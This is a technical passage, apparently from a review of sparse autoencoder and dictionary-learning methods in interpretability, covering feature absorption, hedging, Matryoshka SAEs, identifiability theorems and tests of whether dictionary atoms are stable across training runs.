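Some of the new atoms in a larger dictionary divide up a concept that a smaller dictionary represented with one atom. This is called feature splitting. Dorrell gives the example of base64, a way of writing binary data with ordinary characters. A small SAE had one atom for base64 text, while a larger one had separate atoms for the digits, the letters and the encoded ASCII characters. Feature splitting is often harmless. For example, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports one atom for tokens that start with a capital L and another for tokens that start with a lower-case l. Anyone who wants all the tokens that start with either can use both atoms.

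Feature absorption is harder to notice. In one of the Gemma Scope SAEs, Chanin and colleagues found an atom that was active on most tokens starting with S, but not on "short", where a more specific atom for that word was active instead. The "short" atom's vector had only about a fifth of the main atom's cosine similarity with the "starts with S" direction, but its coefficient was about five times as large, so it supplied roughly the same amount of that direction. Setting its coefficient to zero strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. This effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" direction from the atom's vector.

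A small example shows why sparsity favors this. Let (1, 0) be the direction for "starts with S" and (0, 1) the direction for "short". Suppose a sample contains 5 copies of "short", each with activation (1, 1), and 20 other tokens that start with S, each with activation (1, 0).

A dictionary with the two true directions rebuilds everything exactly. Each "short" needs both atoms, so the coefficients add up to 20 + 10 = 30. If the second atom is replaced with (0.71, 0.71), which points along (1, 1), each "short" needs only that atom, with a coefficient of 1.41, and the total falls to about 27.1. The error is still zero, so any penalty on the coefficients favours the second dictionary. TopK with K = 1 also favours it, because one atom from the first dictionary can't rebuild (1, 1).

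A one-layer encoder can compute these codes. With detection weights (1, −1), the first atom scores 1 on the other S words and 0 on "short". Its vector is still (1, 0), and its most active examples all start with S, so an analyst who checks only those would see nothing wrong.

Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the specific atom can absorb any fraction of the general direction. As that fraction rises, the reconstruction stays perfect and the penalty falls steadily. Dorrell derives a related condition that in an optimal dictionary, no atom is active only when another one is. A dictionary with one atom for "short" and another for every S word would violate this condition, because the "short" atom would be active only when the S-word atom was. Splitting and absorption are therefore poor evidence that a network lacks general concepts, since the method would break up a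 hierarchy even if the network represented it perfectly.

Making the dictionary smaller causes a different problem. With only one atom for the same 25 tokens, the lowest error comes from (0.97, 0.23) rather than (1, 0), because mixing in some of "short" reduces the error from 5 to 3.8. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this hedging, and it requires only a correlation between two concepts, not a hierarchy.

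One test for hedging adds 64 atoms to a trained SAE, continues training, and measures how far the old atoms move along the directions of the new ones. On Gemma-2-2B, the movement was much larger in dictionaries of 4,096 atoms or fewer, but even with 65,536 atoms it was above the random baseline. Widening a dictionary reduces hedging but worsens absorption, so changing the size mostly trades one problem for the other.

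### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues tested whether a larger dictionary only divides up the concepts of a smaller one or also finds new ones. Their method, stitching, moves atoms from the larger SAE into the smaller one along with their encoder weights. They classed an atom from the larger SAE as novel if its cosine similarity to every atom in the smaller one was below 0.7. Adding a novel atom usually lowered the smaller SAE's error, while adding any other atom usually raised it because the reconstruction then included the same content twice. They therefore swapped the other atoms in groups, removing the similar atoms from the smaller SAE at the same time.

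When the dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536 atoms, 657 of the larger dictionary's atoms were novel, meaning they had no close match in the smaller one. Adding them to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. One was active on the phrase "make sure". Differences between training runs don't explain the novel atoms, because 94% of atoms had a close match between SAEs of the same size. The cut-off for a close match is less well justified, since Leask and colleagues chose it by looking at the results and had to lower it to 0.4 for Gemma Scope.

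They then asked whether the atoms of a large dictionary break down further. They trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 atoms of a GPT-2 SAE. In matrix terms, D takes the place of A, so D ≈ Z′D′. With 2,304 atoms, about four active at a time, the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in D. It split an "Albert Einstein" atom into atoms for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of an atom's parts, a language model picked the right atom from five options 73% of the time. Many of the meta-SAE's atoms resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

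Leask and colleagues conclude that SAEs do not find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of units that cannot be broken down further. Their evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete is strong. Their evidence that atoms can be broken down is weaker, because the decomposition left 45% of the variance unexplained, and a network could use an "Einstein" direction as a single unit even if it overlaps with "science" and "German". Their advice to try several dictionary sizes and choose one for the task doesn't depend on whether atoms can be broken down.

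### Measuring absorption

Chanin and colleagues measure absorption with first letters, because the correct answer is always known. For each letter, they:

1. train a linear classifier on the activations to recognise tokens that start with the letter;
2. find the SAE atoms for the letter, starting with the best one and adding another whenever it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03 (needing more than one atom counts as splitting);
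3. collect the tokens that the classifier gets right but on which all of these atoms are inactive;
4. estimate how much the model's preference for the correct letter would fall if they set each active atom's coefficient to zero.

They count an absorption when one atom's effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1 and that atom's vector has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the classifier's. The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of tokens the classifier classifies correctly.

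They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. The true rate is probably higher, because the test misses cases in which several atoms share the absorbed direction or the main atom stays weakly active. The latter happened in their simulations when the strength of the general concept varied. The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to another token.

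### Nested dictionaries

The best-known remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, which did well on SynthSAEBench's hierarchical data. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, choose a series of sizes m and minimise

Σₘ ‖A − Z₁…ₘD₁…ₘ‖²,

where Z₁…ₘ and D₁…ₘ contain only the first m columns of Z and the first m rows of D.

In the "short" example with sizes 1 and 2, the first atom alone leaves an error of 5 if the dictionary has the true directions. In the absorbed dictionary, the first atom is inactive on "short", so the error is 10. The extra term therefore penalizes absorption, and this penalty can outweigh the sparsity it gains.

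Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 atoms and five nested sizes on Gemma-2-2B. With an average of 40 active atoms, they compared them with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Atoms needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

In a separate comparison, a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka atoms and 55% in the BatchTopK atoms, so the Matryoshka atoms shared less content. Most of the Matryoshka SAEs' scores also held steady or improved as the dictionary grew, while other SAEs' scores often got worse. However, the Matryoshka SAEs had slightly higher error and took about 50% longer to train.

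*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that the absorption results concern first letters, and that Matryoshka SAEs had no clear advantage on models trained on board games, where the true features are known. Beyond the absorption results, Bussmann and colleagues also found that Matryoshka SAEs were better at removing one concept from a classifier without disturbing others. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the more recent Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models, with up to 262,000 atoms, also use a Matryoshka loss.

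Nesting can also lead to hedging, as with the single atom in the "short" example, because the innermost level is a very small dictionary. *HiPACE* (2026) likewise needs an extra assumption to show that the first atom represents only the general concept. In their work on hedging, Chanin and colleagues balanced the two problems better by adjusting the weight of each level, but did not eliminate either.

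Matryoshka atoms may also be harder to reproduce than TopK atoms. In one comparison on the vision model DINOv2, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports agreement between training runs of 0.67 for Matryoshka and 0.90 for TopK, with almost the same reconstruction quality.

### Poor solutions where training can stop

In the "short" example, the wrong dictionary scores better on the objective than the right one. Training can also stop at a dictionary that scores poorly on the objective. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) traces this second problem to the objective's shape.

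A convex function is shaped like a bowl, so any minimum is the lowest point overall. Reconstruction error isn't convex in the codes and atoms together. For example, if the activation is 1 and the code z and atom d are single numbers, the error is (1 − zd)². This is zero at z = d = 1 and at z = d = −1, but it is 1 at the point halfway between them. The error is still a parabola in z when d is fixed, and in d when z is fixed, so it is called biconvex, meaning convex in each part separately.

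In an SAE, the two parts are the encoder and the dictionary. The encoder also switches atoms on and off, which breaks the function into pieces. Within each piece, every atom stays active for the same set of features. Tang and colleagues prove that an approximation of the error, which counts only inputs with a single feature, is biconvex within each piece.

Training can get stuck. Suppose an SAE with two atoms and K = 1 is trained on two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first atom is (½, ½) and is active with coefficient 1 for both features, while the second is never active and its encoder and decoder weights are zero. Each feature has an error of ½, so the total is 1. Changing only the dictionary doesn't reduce the error, because (½, ½) is already the best single atom for both features and the other atom is unused. Changing only the encoder doesn't help either, because the unused atom is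 a zero vector. Changing both together could reduce the error to zero.

Tang and colleagues call this a spurious partial minimum. They prove that one exists for every grouping of features that an encoder can produce, provided the grouping assigns at least two features to some atom. They apply the same idea to absorption. If one atom can respond to four breeds of dog, an encoder can also give one breed its own atom and leave the other three together, which creates another point where training can stop.

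This seems less convincing as an explanation of absorption than the argument from sparsity. In the "short" example, the absorbed dictionary has the lower loss, so better optimisation would find it more reliably. If absorption were just a bad stopping point, better optimisation would remove it. The theory shows only that the gradient is zero at these points, not that training usually ends there. The approximation is guaranteed to be close only when inputs contain far fewer than one feature on average, whereas SAEs for language models often use dozens of atoms per token.

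The theory fits dead atoms well. Tang and colleagues trained an SAE with 131,072 atoms on Llama 3.1 8B and found that restarting dead atoms during training lowered the final loss. Restarting an atom changes its encoder and decoder weights together, as the stuck example requires.

Their own remedy is feature anchoring, which adds a penalty that keeps some atoms, and the matching encoder weights, close to directions the analyst already knows. They tested it on artificial data with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, measuring the share of unanchored features that the SAE recovered. Anchoring raised this share from 84.9% to 87.6% for TopK and from 83.7% to 87.3% for Matryoshka, but it stayed at zero for ReLU. In another experiment they report 85.5% for an anchored ReLU SAE, but the average best similarity was only 0.29, which is too low for 85.5% of features to have had a match above 0.9.

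Tang and colleagues anchored 30 atoms to the average CLIP image vectors of ImageNet classes. The share of class averages with a close match rose from zero to about 24%. They don't mention subtracting the overall mean, so the class averages may resemble one another, and an atom anchored to one class could match several others. Anchoring looks modestly helpful for someone who already has labels.

### How many atoms may be active

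For a fixed dictionary, allowing more active atoms can only lower the best possible error, so error is a poor guide to K, as it is to dictionary size. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that K has a correct value for a given dataset. If K is too low, training mixes correlated concepts within atoms because this reduces the error, and if K is too high, training finds other solutions that also mix them. They propose a proxy measure for finding the correct K. In language models, the value it identified coincided with the best results from classifiers that use only a few atoms. By this measure, most commonly used SAEs have too few active atoms.

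Setting K too high reduced the share of features TopK recovered from Tang and colleagues' artificial data. Each input contained about ten features on average. TopK recovered all the features at K = 32, but only 93.9% at K = 64 and 86.7% at K = 128. The dictionary had 16 times as many atoms as there were features, so excess width did little harm here as long as K was low. However, the features were independent, which removes the main cause of absorption.

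In real data, the best number of active atoms may differ between concepts. Chanin and colleagues found the best first-letter atoms in SAEs with about 25 to 50 active atoms in the first half of Gemma-2-2B's layers, and 50 to 100 in the second half. Atoms for rare letters such as Z were best in the sparsest SAEs. Atoms in sparser SAEs tended to be inactive on many tokens that began with their letter, while those in denser SAEs were active on many tokens that didn't.

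### A procedure for the sweep

The analyst has to train several dictionaries and compare them. *What Cohort INRs Encode and Where to Freeze Them* (2026), a study of networks that store images, is a good example. It compared four dictionary sizes and five values of K, and chose 4,096 atoms with K = 32. Reconstruction had nearly stopped improving by 2,048 atoms, but the larger dictionary had more localised atoms, which mattered for the study. With 4,096 atoms, setting K to 16 or less left many of them dead.

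A reasonable procedure for other networks would be:

1. **Choose test concepts.** Include general and specific ones, such as "punctuation" and "comma", and label some examples of each.
2. **Train a grid.** Use at least three sizes, each two to four times the last, and at least three values of K. Keep the data and training time the same, and train each combination at least twice.
3. **Record more than the error.** Measure the error on new data and how much worse the network performs when rebuilt activations replace the real ones. Count dead and near-duplicate atoms. For each test concept, record how many atoms it needs and how often they miss cases that a classifier on the activations catches.
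4. **Choose K before size.** At a middling size, take the K at which a few atoms best detect the test concepts, then check that it still works at the other sizes.
5. **Stitch neighbouring sizes.** Find the atoms in the larger dictionary that have no close match in the smaller one, and test whether adding them lowers the error.

The analyst should stop doubling the dictionary size when doing so adds few novel atoms that matter for the task, or when the general test concepts start to show gaps. In the second case, they can go back to the previous size, keep both dictionaries, or train a Matryoshka SAE.

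Dead atoms are a weaker reason to stop enlarging the dictionary. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), the share of JumpReLU atoms that were ever active on the test data fell from 62% to 22% as the dictionary grew from 4,096 to 65,536 atoms. But the number of active atoms rose from about 2,500 to 14,400, so the larger dictionary still had more of them to examine.

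## Working out when the data determine the atoms

Several dictionaries may fit the activations equally well, even after the constraint, the dictionary size and K have been chosen. As before, an invertible matrix M can turn Z and D into ZM and M⁻¹D without changing their product, unless the constraints rule it out. If they don't, one training run can return "wheel" and "window" while another returns two mixtures of them with the same error.

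Some ambiguity always remains, because doubling an atom and halving its coefficients leaves the product unchanged, and so does renumbering the atoms. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) therefore calls a factorisation identifiable if every exact solution matches the true one up to reordering and rescaling. To meet this definition, the constraints must exclude every M except those with exactly one non-zero entry in each row and column.

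### Perpendicular atoms and independent codes

Requiring perpendicular atoms of length one excludes every M except rotations and reflections. This fixes the space that the atoms span but not the axes within it, since we can turn two perpendicular atoms by 30 degrees in their plane and still rebuild the same activations. PCA settles the axes by also requiring uncorrelated codes. Suppose two uncorrelated codes have variances v₁ and v₂. If we turn their atoms by an angle θ, the new codes have covariance

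(v₂ − v₁) sin θ cos θ.

When the variances differ, this is zero only at multiples of 90 degrees, which merely swap the atoms or flip their signs. When the variances are equal, it is zero at every angle. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) states the general result that PCA finds the true concept directions if they are perpendicular and their codes are uncorrelated, with non-zero and unequal variances.

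Independent component analysis (ICA) replaces the requirement that atoms be orthogonal with the assumption that codes are statistically independent and that at most one follows a normal distribution. The limit on normal codes is needed because independent normal variables with equal variances form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. ICA in this form can't find more atoms than the layer has dimensions, and few analysts would expect related concepts such as "car" and "wheel" to occur independently.

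### Non-negative atoms

NMF can fit the activations (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2) exactly in many ways. It can use the first two as atoms, with the codes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½), or it can use the axes (1, 0) and (0, 1), with the activations themselves as codes. Any other pair also works if one atom lies between (1, 0) and (3, 1) and the other between (0, 1) and (1, 3). The earlier example of wheels and windows had a single answer because its outermost activations lay on the axes, which left no room for other atoms.

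Two simple checks can show that an NMF solution isn't unique. Suppose atom d₁ is positive at every neuron where d₂ is. We can then subtract a small multiple of d₂ from d₁ without making any entry negative, and raise the coefficients of d₂ to compensate:

z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ = z₁(d₁ − εd₂) + (z₂ + εz₁)d₂.

The codes allow a similar move if the first atom is active in every activation that uses the second:

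z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ = (z₁ − εz₂)d₁ + z₂(d₂ + εd₁).

If every crop with a hubcap also shows a wheel, for example, NMF can mix some "wheel" into the "hubcap" atom without increasing the reconstruction error. Hierarchies of concepts therefore make the atoms ambiguous here too, even without a sparsity penalty.

The best-known condition that guarantees uniqueness is separability. In a concept dictionary, the codes are separable if every atom has at least one activation that contains only that atom. According to *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025), the condition began in the analysis of satellite-style images with many colour bands, where it required each material to fill at least one pixel by itself. Donoho and Stodden gave it its name.

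Separable codes alone don't guarantee unique atoms. In the example, the solution with atoms (3, 1) and (1, 3) has separable codes, but the axes also fit the data as atoms. The atoms are unique if the dictionary is separable too, meaning that every atom has a neuron that no other atom uses. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) describes this pair of conditions as rather strong and says that most datasets don't satisfy it.

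A weaker condition, called "sufficiently scattered", also guarantees uniqueness when both factors meet it and the number of atoms equals the rank of A. It allows the codes to be mixtures as long as they spread out enough. We can picture the possible codes for three atoms as a triangle with a pure example at each corner. Separability requires points at the corners, while the weaker condition roughly requires the points to surround the largest circle that fits inside the triangle. The code (1, 0.4, 0) and its five rearrangements meet the weaker condition even though none is pure, but they no longer meet it if we replace 0.4 with 0.6.

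This is a reason to prefer one row of A per image position, as in ICE, to CRAFT's averages over crops. Averaging a crop mixes the contents of its positions, so nearly pure rows become rarer. But the dictionary may be the bigger obstacle. *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) says that the codes typically pass the test because they are sparse, while the other factor, here the dictionary, often fails it, as in imaging. One atom with a positive weight on every neuron is enough to make the dictionary fail.

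Adding a preference can break the tie, but different preferences lead to different atoms. Minimum-volume NMF favours atoms that enclose the data tightly, which in the example are (3, 1) and (1, 3). A penalty on the non-zero entries of the dictionary favours the axes. The three activations don't show which preference is right.

### Sparse codes

With more atoms than dimensions, even a known dictionary may not determine the codes. Take the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which might stand for "wheel", "window" and "wheel and window". The activation (1, 2) has two codes with two non-zero entries each:

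(1, 2) = 1·(1, 0) + 2·(0, 1) = 1·(0, 1) + 1·(1, 1).

The codes are (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 1). Both include the window atom, but with different coefficients (2 and 1), and they differ in which other atom is present.

The standard way to prevent this is to require every set of 2K atoms to be linearly independent. Suppose two codes with at most K non-zero entries rebuild the same activation. Their difference has at most 2K non-zero entries and rebuilds the zero vector. A weighted sum of independent atoms is zero only if every coefficient is zero, so the two codes are the same. The example, where K is 2, fails the condition because three or more vectors in a plane can't be independent. Researchers often state the condition as a requirement that the dictionary's spark, the size of its smallest set of linearly dependent atoms, be greater than 2K.

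With enough varied data, the same condition also makes the dictionary unique. Aharon and colleagues proved this in 2006, on the assumption that the competing dictionary satisfies the condition too. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, removed that assumption. Their argument compares the flat subspaces that small groups of atoms span:

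1. Collect many activations that use the same K atoms in different proportions. Together they span a K-dimensional subspace.
2. A rival dictionary has only finitely many sets of K atoms. With enough activations, K linearly independent ones must share one of these sets, which therefore spans the same subspace.
3. Compare subspaces that overlap. For K = 2, the "wheel and window" plane and the "wheel and tree" plane meet only along the "wheel" line. The rival's planes must meet there too, so it also has an atom along that line.

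For small problems, the theorem applies with little data. Ten atoms with K = 2 form 45 pairs, and three random activations per pair, 135 in total, give a unique dictionary with probability one. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had 4,096 atoms and K = 40, which allows about 3 × 10⁹⁶ combinations. Their training data had about 512 million activations, so almost every combination must have been missing, and the theorem does not guarantee a unique dictionary. Hillar and Sommer stress that their sample sizes are sufficient but not necessary, and that dictionary learning succeeds with less data in experiments.

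Hillar and Sommer also warn against judging a dictionary by how its atoms look. When researchers compressed small patches of photographs with a random matrix and learned a dictionary from the result, the atoms looked like noise. But correlating the codes with the original patches recovered the edge-like patterns that sparse coding normally finds in photographs, which showed that the codes were right.

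*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that SAEs fully and uniquely recover the features in an extreme case, where almost no activation contains more than one feature. A layer with dozens of active concepts per token is far from meeting this condition.

### One theorem for several methods

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, derive results for ICA and sparse coding from a single theorem. A model in their framework combines a distribution of codes with a rule that turns codes into activations. Suppose two permitted models produce the same distribution of activations, and different codes always lead to different activations. Then some transformation converts the first model's codes into the second's, and it has to satisfy two requirements:

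- It turns one permitted distribution of codes into another.
- A permitted dictionary applied to the transformed codes gives the same activations as a permitted dictionary applied to the originals.

Each of the two requirements defines a set of transformations. The atoms are identifiable if the two sets have only reorderings and rescalings in common. Proving identifiability for a new method therefore means finding which transformations belong to both sets.

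In ICA, a linear dictionary allows any invertible matrix as the transformation. Independent codes with variance one reduce these to rotations and reflections, and the ban on normal distributions leaves only reorderings and sign flips. (The paper's statement omits the sign flips, though reversing the sign of a code keeps it independent and leaves its variance unchanged.)

In sparse coding, the transformation must be linear and must turn every code with at most K non-zero entries into another such code. With K = 1 and two atoms, a rotation by 45 degrees is ruled out because it sends (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71), which has two non-zero entries. For larger K, the transformation maps each subspace spanned by K axes onto another such subspace. Each axis is the intersection of all the subspaces of this kind that contain it, so the transformation maps each axis onto an axis.

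This guarantee doesn't cover ordinary SAEs because nothing in their training keeps the spark above 2K. Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking the condition after training, but passing the check would show only that the solution is unique among dictionaries that satisfy the condition. An exact check is intractable for large dictionaries, so they point to lower bounds based on coherence, which are easier to compute.

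Dictionaries of the sizes people use can't pass the usual coherence test, however good they are. The test guarantees unique codes if no two atoms have a similarity above 1/(2K − 1) in absolute value, which is 0.013 for K = 40. But among any 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, some pair must have a similarity of at least 0.033, so a dictionary of that size could pass only if K were 15 or less.

The missing spark constraint may matter less than it appears. If we fill a dictionary with random numbers, every set of 768 atoms is linearly independent with probability one, and a trained dictionary probably comes close to this unless some atoms are duplicates. But linear independence is a very weak condition when the reconstruction is imperfect. Two atoms one degree apart are independent, but replacing one with the other changes the reconstruction by less than 2% of the coefficient's size. If the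 SAE's error is already much larger than that, the swap barely affects it.

The theorem's other assumptions are also demanding. Every combination of K atoms must be possible, and coefficients must take both signs, which TopK and ReLU rule out. The activations must follow the model, and Squires and Ravikumar leave open what happens when none of the permitted models fits the data.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

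Most of these theorems compare dictionaries with the same number of atoms and the same K, but an analyst knows neither number in advance. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows the number of features to be unknown and identifies the smallest set that accounts for the data. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) lets both numbers vary.

Suppose that the activations are exact, non-negative combinations of at most K out of M atoms, that every combination of K atoms occurs with richly varied coefficients, and that small groups of atoms are far from linearly dependent. Then no other dictionary that meets the same independence requirement can describe the activations exactly with fewer than K active atoms. If such a dictionary has fewer than M atoms in total, it must sometimes use at least 2K of them at once.

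They illustrate this informally with a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day could save words by inventing one for the pair. But describing a tree on its own would then take two words, the invented one and another that cancels the pavement, so there is no saving.

This helps with the objection that one can always trade a few more atoms for slightly sparser codes. If the data really have this form, the trade isn't available without some error. But the richness condition excludes hierarchies, in which a specific concept never occurs without the general one. Peng and colleagues handle these separately, using the identity

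zₚaₚ + z꜀a꜀ = (zₚ + λz꜀)aₚ + z꜀(a꜀ − λaₚ),

where p is the general concept, c is the specific one and λ is not negative. In the earlier example of tokens that start with S, "short" had the activation (1, 1), the sum of "starts with S" at (1, 0) and "short" at (0, 1). With λ = 1, it becomes twice (1, 0) plus (−1, 1). The "short" atom now points in a different direction, but both atoms are active on exactly the same tokens as before.

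So in a hierarchy, the data may determine when an atom is active but not its direction. This ambiguity matters to an analyst who wants to steer with the atom, since adding (−1, 1) to an activation also weakens "starts with S". It matters less to someone who uses the atom only to detect the word "short".

### When the reconstruction is imperfect

Real SAEs always reconstruct their inputs with some error, so we can learn little about them from theorems that assume exact reconstruction. Nelson and colleagues prove two results about SAEs that allow for this error.

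The first shows that a stable dictionary need not give stable codes. It constructs a dictionary with two interchangeable sets of atoms. The simplest version has K = 2 and the four atoms (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The activation (3, 3) is 3 times the first atom plus 3 times the second, and also about 2.24 times the third plus 2.24 times the fourth. One encoder can always use the first pair and another the second, so their reconstructions are identical but their active atoms never match.

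This is an existence proof that uses an artificial dictionary whose atoms all lie in a space of only K dimensions. Nelson and colleagues are right that comparing atoms alone can miss a disagreement between two SAEs. They also say in their abstract that they show theoretically that SAEs are highly unstable, but one specially built dictionary can't establish that.

The second result gives conditions under which two SAEs must nearly agree on both atoms and codes. The main one is an approximate version of the restricted isometry property, a standard condition in signal processing. Take any two activations and pool the atoms they use. For every code z on the pooled atoms,

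(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖zD‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖².

The pooled atoms are perpendicular if δ is 0 and nearly perpendicular if it is small. The classical property requires them to be nearly perpendicular for every possible combination of atoms, which is infeasible to check, while Nelson and colleagues require this only for combinations that occur in the data.

They also assume that each atom is the only one shared by some pair of activations, that any two atoms sometimes occur apart, that the coefficients vary in every direction, and that the error is small on every input. The proof then follows the same route as Hillar and Sommer's, with a margin for error at each step:

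1. The atoms active in one activation span a K-dimensional patch. The isometry condition keeps patches with different atoms at a clear angle to one another.
2. Both SAEs rebuild the same activations closely, so each patch of the first SAE must lie near a patch of the second.
3. Two patches that share one atom in the first SAE correspond to two patches that share exactly one atom in the second, and the two shared atoms must be close.
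4. Matching all the atoms this way pairs the dictionaries one-to-one, up to sign. Nearly equal atoms and nearly equal reconstructions then force the codes to be nearly equal.

The published proof had a gap. It assumed that each set of atoms occurs with a varied batch of coefficients, but step 2 needs a varied batch whose members also share a set of atoms in the second SAE. Nelson and colleagues found the gap while translating the proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, with help from GPT-6 Astra. They repaired it by assuming that the coefficients fill a region with some volume, so that enough variety remains when the second SAE divides the activations among its own sets. The Lean proof covers non-probabilistic versions of the theorems.

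The theorem is more useful as a guide than as a guarantee. With K = 40 and activations of length one, the formal version requires the error on every input to be less than about 0.7% of the activation's length, even if the other constants take their best possible values. The average squared errors on Pythia-160M, between 0.15 and 0.18, correspond to errors of about 40% of that length. Nelson and colleagues measure how far the pooled atoms depart from perpendicular on average, whereas δ depends on the worst case. In their experiments, penalizing these departures did not consistently make SAEs agree more, so the theorem doesn't yet predict how real training runs behave.

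### A unique answer can be wrong

All these theorems show that a method finds a model's atoms if the activations follow that model, but they can't show that the activations do follow it. Atoms can be unique without being helpful. On the three images of wheels and windows, PCA would return the same atoms on every rerun because their eigenvalues differed, but each atom mixed the two objects.

Peng and colleagues likewise note that their theorem doesn't prove that atoms exist. Its conclusion is so strong, they add, that it might count against the linear representation hypothesis, because SAEs trained from different random starting points learn different features. To test the hypothesis, they derive the prediction that a dictionary too small to hold every atom should still find the most common ones, provided K is suitable and the error is near the minimum. An atom is certain to appear if it is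 common enough compared with the total frequency of all the atoms that rank too low to fit.

Features of a small SAE should therefore reappear in larger ones. On two text-embedding models, about 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 atoms had a match in each of five larger SAEs, the largest with 131,072 atoms. General concepts that disappear as the dictionary grows should also return as it grows further. The atom for words starting with "a" got worse as the SAE grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. The dip vanished when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the same K as the largest, so too small a K may explain much of what looks like splitting.

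This is better evidence than the uniqueness theorem alone, because the prediction could have failed. It still doesn't prove that the network uses those atoms. The match required a cosine similarity of only 0.7, which is an angle of about 45 degrees, and SAEs with the same architecture could share a bias that makes them agree on the wrong directions.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose a rival theory in *Concept Component Analysis*, starting from the fact that language models learn by predicting the next token. They treat concepts such as tense or topic as hidden variables that generate both the text so far and the next token. They then ask what a model's final activation vector must contain if its predictions are right.

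The model scores each token by the inner product of the activation with a vector for that token. The difference between two tokens' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, and those probabilities depend on the concepts. If enough tokens have independent vectors, one can solve for the activation from the scores. Liu and colleagues show that the result is approximately

a ≈ ℓD + b,

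where b is a constant offset and ℓ lists the log-probability of each value of each concept, given the text so far. They need two further assumptions: the text nearly determines the concepts, and knowing the next token shifts the probabilities of the concepts only slightly.

This is still a linear sum of atoms, but each coefficient is the logarithm of a concept's probability. A coefficient of zero therefore means that the concept is certainly present, whereas in an SAE it means that the concept is absent. A concept with probability 0.99 has a coefficient of −0.01, and one with probability 0.001 has a coefficient of −6.9. Most concepts are absent from most texts, so most coefficients are large negative numbers and the code is not sparse. If this theory is right, an SAE puts its sparsity constraint on the wrong quantity.

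Concept Component Analysis (ConCA) therefore penalises an approximate exponential of the codes, which converts them from log-probabilities into something like probabilities. It also replaces the encoder's ReLU or TopK step with a form of normalisation, but keeps the decoder linear.

ConCA may have the better model of what activations contain, but its sparsity assumption doesn't make the solution unique. Liu and colleagues appeal to the theory of sparse dictionary learning, whose theorems assume that most coefficients are exactly zero. ConCA's coefficients become small only after exponentiation. Before that, they can vary freely between, say, −5 and −10. If they vary independently and outnumber the activation's dimensions, many different codes give the same activation, so no encoder can recover every coefficient.

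Liu and colleagues compared ConCA with three kinds of SAE on models from the Pythia, Gemma and Qwen families. They used 27 counterfactual pairs of texts, each differing in one concept, to train a linear classifier that estimates that concept's log-probability. The best ConCA version's features correlated with these estimates at about 0.70 to 0.80, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for the SAEs. It also did better on nearly all of eight tests on data that differed from the training data. On the 113 probing datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, it often scored higher with few examples, but the differences were not statistically significant.

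The correlation test favours ConCA because the test's target comes from the theory behind ConCA. An SAE sets its weaker responses to zero, which lowers its correlation with the smooth output of a linear classifier even when both track the same concept. Much of ConCA's advantage could come from keeping those weaker responses, whether or not activations contain log-probabilities.

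## Repeating the fit to see which atoms return

The uniqueness theorems rest on assumptions that real dictionaries rarely meet, but an analyst can always fit the dictionary again and check whether the same atoms return. This check doesn't require knowing the true concepts. Agreement between two runs doesn't prove that the concepts are correct, since both runs may contain the same mistake. But if the runs return different lists of concepts, at least one list must be wrong or incomplete.

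### The test and its formula

A full test has four steps:

1. Fit the dictionary again with a new random seed, or on a new sample of activations, and keep all other settings the same. PCA has no random start, so only a new sample can test it.
2. Scale every atom to length one and pair the atoms of the two dictionaries one-to-one, choosing the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing exactly.
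3. Average the similarities of the pairs.
4. Put the second run's codes in the order of the first run's atoms, and check whether both runs use the same atoms for the same inputs.

The second and third steps give the stability score. For two dictionaries D and D′ with m atoms each,

stability(D, D′) = max over π of (1/m) Σⱼ dⱼ · d′π(j),

where π is a one-to-one pairing that assigns atom π(j) of the second dictionary to atom j of the first. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues define the score this way but also let the pairing flip an atom's sign. That suits signed codes. With non-negative codes, an atom and its negative respond to different inputs, so counting them as a match overstates the agreement.

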